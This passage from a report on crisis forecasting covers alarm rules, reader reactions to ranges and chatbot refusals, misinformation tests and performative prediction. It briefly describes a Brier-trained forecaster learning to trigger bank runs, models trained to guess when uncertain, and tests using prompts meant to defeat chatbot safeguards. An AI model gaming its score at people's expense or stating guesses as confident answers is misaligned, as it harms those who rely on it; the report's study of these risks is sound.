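| Move to 81% | +0.046 | −0.008 | +0.008 |
| Cut to 60% | +0.090 | −0.090 | −0.037 |
| Abstain, so that users fall back on 50% | +0.080 | −0.160 | −0.089 |

Cutting the forecast to 60% would be right in a crisis, but doing so at every alarm does harm on average, because it helps only if more than half the alarms are real, and here only 30% are. The best response is to weight the crisis and ordinary forecasts by their probabilities, which gives 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 90% = 81%. This forecast is also less sensitive to mistakes about the detector's reliability. If the detector actually goes off on 20% of ordinary days, moving to 81% still helps slightly, while cutting to 60% worsens the average score by 0.059 per alarm.

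Over the 1,000 days, forecasting 81% achieves only about a quarter of the improvement possible with a perfect detector. A second detector could help a lot if its mistakes were independent of the first's. With the same error rates, both would go off on 32 crisis days and about 10 ordinary ones, so 77% of the joint alarms would be real, and the best forecast after a joint alarm would be 67%. In practice, news counts and share prices often react to the same headlines, so the improvement would be smaller.

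Running the forecast again is the response that does the least harm when an alarm is false. Doing so for all 95 false alarms would cost $760 at $8 a forecast, and it wouldn't deliberately make any forecast worse. An operator can therefore use a sensitive alarm to trigger new forecasts and require much stronger evidence before abstaining.

### Returning to normal

It is harder to tell when a crisis has ended. Kleinberg's method applies a penalty each time a burst starts but none when it ends, so in the prime minister example it would treat two bursts less than about nine hours apart as one. But it can do this only once the second burst has begun, so during the pause the operator doesn't know whether the revolt is over or has only stopped for the night.

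Evidence of calm also builds up slowly. In the example with two regimes, a day with a 3% price move multiplies the odds of turbulence by 18, while a day with a 0.5% move divides them by only about 2.7. It takes about three of these calm days to cancel out one turbulent day.

A proportional response avoids the need for an all-clear. If the probability of a crisis is *c*, the system changes its 90% forecast to

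90% − 30% × *c*

As *c* rises from 7% to 58% and then 96%, the forecast falls from 88% to 73% and then 61%, and it rises again as *c* declines. Abstaining is all-or-nothing, so a system that abstains needs two thresholds to avoid switching back and forth every few hours. It might stop forecasting when *c* passes 80% and start again only when *c* falls below 40%.

Forecasts may still be unreliable after the news quiets down. After a revolt, for example, a new government may behave differently from the one in the system's records. Before removing the correction, an operator should check how accurately the system has answered short-term questions asked since the crisis began.

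It is best to set all these thresholds before a crisis. Anyone can then test the rule on past news, count its false alarms, and later confirm from the logs that the operator followed it. When someone decides during a coup, there is often no record of the alarms they considered and ignored, and it is hard to tell whether a decision that turned out well was sound or lucky.

A fixed rule can still be wrong for a crisis that nobody foresaw, and people may have good reasons to suspend it, as bank regulators did in March 2020. The operator can allow this if whoever overrides the rule writes down the reason before the outcome is known. The system should also keep recording the forecast the rule would have produced, so people can score both forecasts afterwards.

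## What wide ranges and refusals do to the people who use them

Even a sound rule for when to widen ranges or refuse to forecast can cause harm during a crisis if readers misunderstand the result. Readers might stop trusting a system that gives wide ranges, or take a refusal to mean that nothing is wrong. Researchers have tested some of these reactions, but mostly with weather forecasts and official statistics.

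### Deciding whether to salt the roads

In 2012 the psychologists Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc published three experiments in which people played the manager of a road maintenance company. The players saw forecasts of the overnight low temperature and chose between paying to salt the roads and risking a penalty if ice formed. Some saw only a single temperature, while others also saw a numerical estimate of the uncertainty, advice on whether to salt, or both.

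In Joslyn and LeClerc's experiment, people who saw uncertainty estimates were more likely to salt roads when they should have, wasted less salt, and trusted the forecasts more. When the forecasts were less accurate, people who saw only a temperature became reluctant to act on them. Uncertainty estimates weakened this reaction. Advice alone didn't improve decisions, but people made the best decisions when they had both advice and an uncertainty estimate.

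*The Effects of the Use of Uncertainty Estimates on Weather-Related Decision-Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2011) suggests a reason for the extra trust. If the temperature falls to −1°C, a forecast of 1°C looks wrong, but a range of −2°C to 4°C looks right. This supports stating the uncertainty in a crisis, when errors may grow. It also means a system could protect its reputation with ranges too wide to be useful.

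Adding a verbal warning such as "low confidence" to a range is less reliable, because it doesn't always make readers more careful. *Uncertain About Uncertainty* measured the forecast temperature at which each person switched between taking precautions against cold and taking none. When the forecaster also expressed low confidence, 32–41% of people took more risk than before, depending on the width of the range.

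### Do ranges reduce trust?

The best-known experiments on trust used facts, not forecasts. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, 1,122 people read about unemployment in the United Kingdom, tigers in India or global warming. They saw a single figure, a figure with a range, or a figure with a note that it could be somewhat higher or lower. They then rated their trust from 1 to 7.

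| What people read | Trust in the number | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
| Figure only | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Figure and range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Figure and sentence | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range had no statistically significant effect on trust in the number, but the sentence clearly reduced it. The researchers then tested a range on the BBC News website, where 1,531 readers answered questions about an article on unemployment. Those who saw "between 3.7% and 4.1%" beside the 3.9% rate considered the figure less certain but trusted it about as much.

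In the second experiment, halving or doubling the width of the range had no clear effect on how uncertain people thought the unemployment figure was, which is less encouraging for supporters of widening. People seem to have noticed the range but not its size. But even the widest range extended only about 10% either side of the figure, and readers had nothing to compare it with. An operator who triples a range in a crisis should probably show the usual range next to it.

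In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (2023), Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues tested how stating uncertainty affects trust in facts and forecasts. Early in the pandemic, they told 10,519 people in 12 countries that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care. Adding "range between 10% and 34%" slightly reduced trust in the number but not in its source. In a second study, 2,309 people in the United Kingdom read estimates of current or future COVID-19 deaths. Ranges again had little effect on trust, even for future deaths, but saying the number was uncertain without giving a range could reduce trust in both the number and its source.

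Kerr and colleagues cite one study with the opposite result, where people who saw a range for future COVID-19 deaths expressed less trust in scientists. People also react differently to ranges, which averages don't show. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports that in several studies, 25–49% of people took ranges for environmental health risks as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8–20% took them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. Still, the evidence gives operators little reason to hide a wide range for fear of losing trust.

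### How people react when a chatbot declines

Refusals are less popular. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 Americans an AI system's responses to 18 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance. The system refused none, two or four of the questions, depending on the group, and gave a mix of true and false answers to the rest.

People recognised that the false answers were less accurate than the true ones, but still found the false answers more satisfying than refusals. On a satisfaction scale from 1 to 5, unexplained refusals averaged about 1.2, while true and false answers together averaged almost two points higher.

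When the system refused two questions, giving a reason, such as conflicting information, raised satisfaction with the refusals to 1.9. When it refused four, giving a reason raised the score only to 1.4, an increase that could be due to chance. This matters in a crisis because a system that abstains may refuse many related questions in one evening.

Nahar and colleagues found no sign that refusing some questions makes a system's other answers more credible. People rated the answers of systems that sometimes refused as no more accurate than those of the system that always answered. Refusals didn't lower people's overall opinion of the system either, except among those who most disliked uncertainty, who were also worse at telling true answers from false ones.

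The questions in Nahar and colleagues' study were factual, and nothing depended on the answers. Someone deciding whether to evacuate a town might appreciate a refusal more. The study measured opinions rather than what people did next, but it cites an earlier experiment in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on a language model, which is the desired effect when a forecast is shaky.

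Developers often train language models on human ratings, so if people prefer a wrong answer to a refusal, training may teach the model to guess. Training for reasoning may also encourage guessing. *AbstentionBench (2025)* reports that two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than versions without that training, and often gave a definite answer after expressing doubt while reasoning.

### Chatbots and breaking news

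Chatbots now decline questions about the news less often than they used to. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, regularly tests whether leading chatbots repeat false claims that are circulating online. The tests cover reports of events, not forecasts. The testers put ten false claims to each chatbot in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumes the claim is true, and as a request from someone trying to get around the chatbot's safeguards (Euronews, 2025).

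NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that the share of prompts chatbots left unanswered fell from 31% in August 2024 to zero in August 2025, while the share of responses repeating a false claim rose from 18% to 35%. NewsGuard attributes this to chatbots searching the web and treating unreliable sites as credible. The table adds figures for June and July 2025, and its last column excludes the prompts that chatbots declined.

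| Month | Repeated the claim | No answer | Corrected the claim | False share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% | 26% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% | 32% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% | 21% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% | 35% |

Over the year, chatbots repeated more false claims but also corrected more of them. If they had answered every question in August 2024, and been wrong as often as they were on the ones they did answer, they would have repeated 26% of the claims. Answering more questions therefore explains only about half of the rise to 35%, unless the questions they used to decline were harder than the rest.

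The false share also varies a lot from month to month. Among the months shown here, the rate in NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) is the lowest since the previous August's 18%, even though chatbots answered 95% of the prompts. June's rate was higher, and NewsGuard (2025) notes that during fast-moving events, false claims can spread before accurate reporting is available. That is plausible, but each month has only ten claims, and some are more convincing than others.

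NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found that 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time in January 2026. That July, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reported that six chatbots, asked 30 questions based on false stories from Russia, China and Iran, corrected the stories about three-quarters of the time. The two sets of figures aren't comparable, because NPR used no prompts designed to defeat safeguards. But the chatbots NPR tested also failed less often than search engines did, which matters because many people would use a search engine if a chatbot declined to answer.

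Chatbots can also answer questions about the day's news accurately but do much worse when a question contains a mistake. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) tested six of them on 2,100 multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC stories, and the best answered about 95% correctly. When the researchers inserted a small falsehood into some questions, the accuracy of four leading models fell from 88–96% to between 19% and 70%.

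People following a crisis often ask questions with mistakes in them. Someone might ask whether the prime minister will survive "now that the finance minister has resigned", when the resignation is only a rumour. An LLM forecaster that accepts the premise will give a forecast for the wrong situation. It would be better to say that the resignation is unconfirmed and then answer, which avoids both a refusal and a misleading forecast.

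The news tests suggest that commercial pressure favours answering, though they don't show how often forecasters should abstain. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that developers had updated their chatbots to respond to more prompts instead of declining. A fact-checker can usually expose a false news report within days, but it takes much longer to discover that a system's 60% forecasts are too high. Its operator will therefore hear complaints about refusals long before seeing evidence that the refusals were justified.

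### When a forecast changes what happens

A forecasting system might abstain because its forecast may be wrong, or because the forecast may do harm if people believe it. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton described a sound bank that fails because depositors hear a rumour that it is failing and withdraw their money.

In 2020 Juan Perdomo and colleagues described this problem mathematically and called it performative prediction. They looked for forecasts that stay accurate after people act on them. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) calls such a forecast a fixed point.

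Suppose a bank has a 20% chance of a run next week if nobody publishes a forecast. Depositors ignore published forecasts below 10%, but anything higher makes them rush to withdraw their money, raising the chance of a run to 98%.

| Published forecast | Chance of a run | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | |
| 5% | 20% | 0.18 |
| 20% | 98% | 0.63 |
| 98% | 98% | 0.02 |

The 20% forecast is correct only while it stays private. The only accurate public forecast is 98%, because publishing it causes the run. That forecast also gets by far the best Brier score, so a system trained to minimise its Brier score could learn to start panics. This is the strongest argument for not publishing forecasts even when the system is perfectly calibrated.

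Other forecasts are self-defeating. If a warning about an epidemic persuades people to stay at home, fewer will fall ill than the system predicted, and the forecast will look wrong even though publishing it was right. A 60% forecast that a prime minister will leave office could be self-fulfilling or self-defeating, since it might encourage undecided ministers to desert or frighten the prime minister into making concessions. Suppose the concessions have the larger effect, and the real chance of departure is 70% minus half the published forecast. Publishing 60% then lowers the chance to 40%, and the only forecast that stays accurate once published is about 47%.

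*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that forecasters can always predict social events accurately, no matter how the predictions affect those events, but also shows that these predictions are often undesirable. Even with accurate forecasts, then, someone still has to decide which outcomes forecasters should avoid encouraging.

The documented cases are milder than the bank example. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions (2022)* mentions the property website Zillow, whose house-price estimates affect what buyers pay. The Black-Scholes-Merton option-pricing formula became more accurate as traders started to use it. These examples show that predictions can influence markets, but not that a chatbot's forecast would be enough to cause a bank run.

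The usual argument against withholding forecasts is that prediction markets and pundits will publish theirs anyway. This is convincing when a well-known price exists. If Polymarket already shows a 25% chance that a bank will fail, another forecast of 25% adds little, and withholding it mainly disadvantages people who don't follow the market. The argument is weaker for a small bank that no market covers, especially if many of its customers ask the same chatbot. Harford also worries about who controls these systems, because people often make predictions to shape the future as well as to describe it.

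Withholding only the alarming forecasts wouldn't work. If a system answers when the chance of a bank run is below 10% and refuses when it is higher, depositors will learn to treat a refusal as a warning. To avoid this, the system would have to refuse every question about runs on named banks, even banks it considers safe. The operator could still send the forecasts privately to the banking regulator, which can lend the bank money before depositors panic. But private forecasts are valuable to anyone who wants to bet against the bank, so the operator would need to prevent leaks.

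### Wording a forecast for someone who must act tonight

Suppose a disease is spreading in a city, and a health official has to decide tonight whether to open a spare hospital ward. The ward will be needed if there are more than 500 cases next week. The official could receive any of these four messages.

| Message | What it helps with | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| "There is a 35% chance of more than 500 cases." | Deciding whether the risk justifies opening the ward | It looks the same whether the evidence is good or poor |
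| "The 90% range is 150 to 1,400 cases." | Seeing how bad things could get | The official may plan for the middle of the range |
| "Expect 900 cases if the disease has reached the schools, and 250 if it hasn't." | Knowing what to find out | The official may pick the more convenient scenario |
| "I can't forecast this outbreak." | Knowing to look elsewhere | The official may think there is no cause for alarm |

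If opening the ward unnecessarily would do a quarter as much harm as not having it when needed, the official should open it whenever the chance of more than 500 cases is above 20%. The official needs the probability itself to make this decision, because if 500 falls inside a range with 5% of outcomes beyond each end, the chance of more than 500 cases could be anywhere from 5% to 95%. The range is more useful for deciding how many beds to prepare.

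Readers could mistake a scenario without probabilities for a forecast, as with the Bank of England's in 2020. A system that refuses to forecast should at least explain why, withdraw any earlier forecast and say that the risk may be high. For example, it could say, "Two hospitals have stopped reporting cases, so I can't give a reliable forecast. I'm withdrawing yesterday's figure of 200. The true number could be much higher."

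Where a warning appears in the message also matters. In NPR's test, Meta AI repeated a false story about Ukrainian soldiers and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation. An official in a hurry may not read that far. The time of the latest information should also be near the top, because Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* found that chatbots sometimes present outdated information as current.

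A system that can still forecast the outbreak could combine the useful parts of these messages:

"There is a 35% chance of more than 500 cases next week, based on reports up to 6 p.m. I have made only 12 earlier forecasts of outbreaks growing this fast. The chance is about 75% if the disease has reached the schools and 18% if it hasn't. The next forecast is due at 9 p.m."

The official learns more from the number of earlier forecasts than they would from "low confidence." One of the two conditional probabilities is above the official's 20% threshold and the other is below it, so a phone call to the schools tonight could change the decision.
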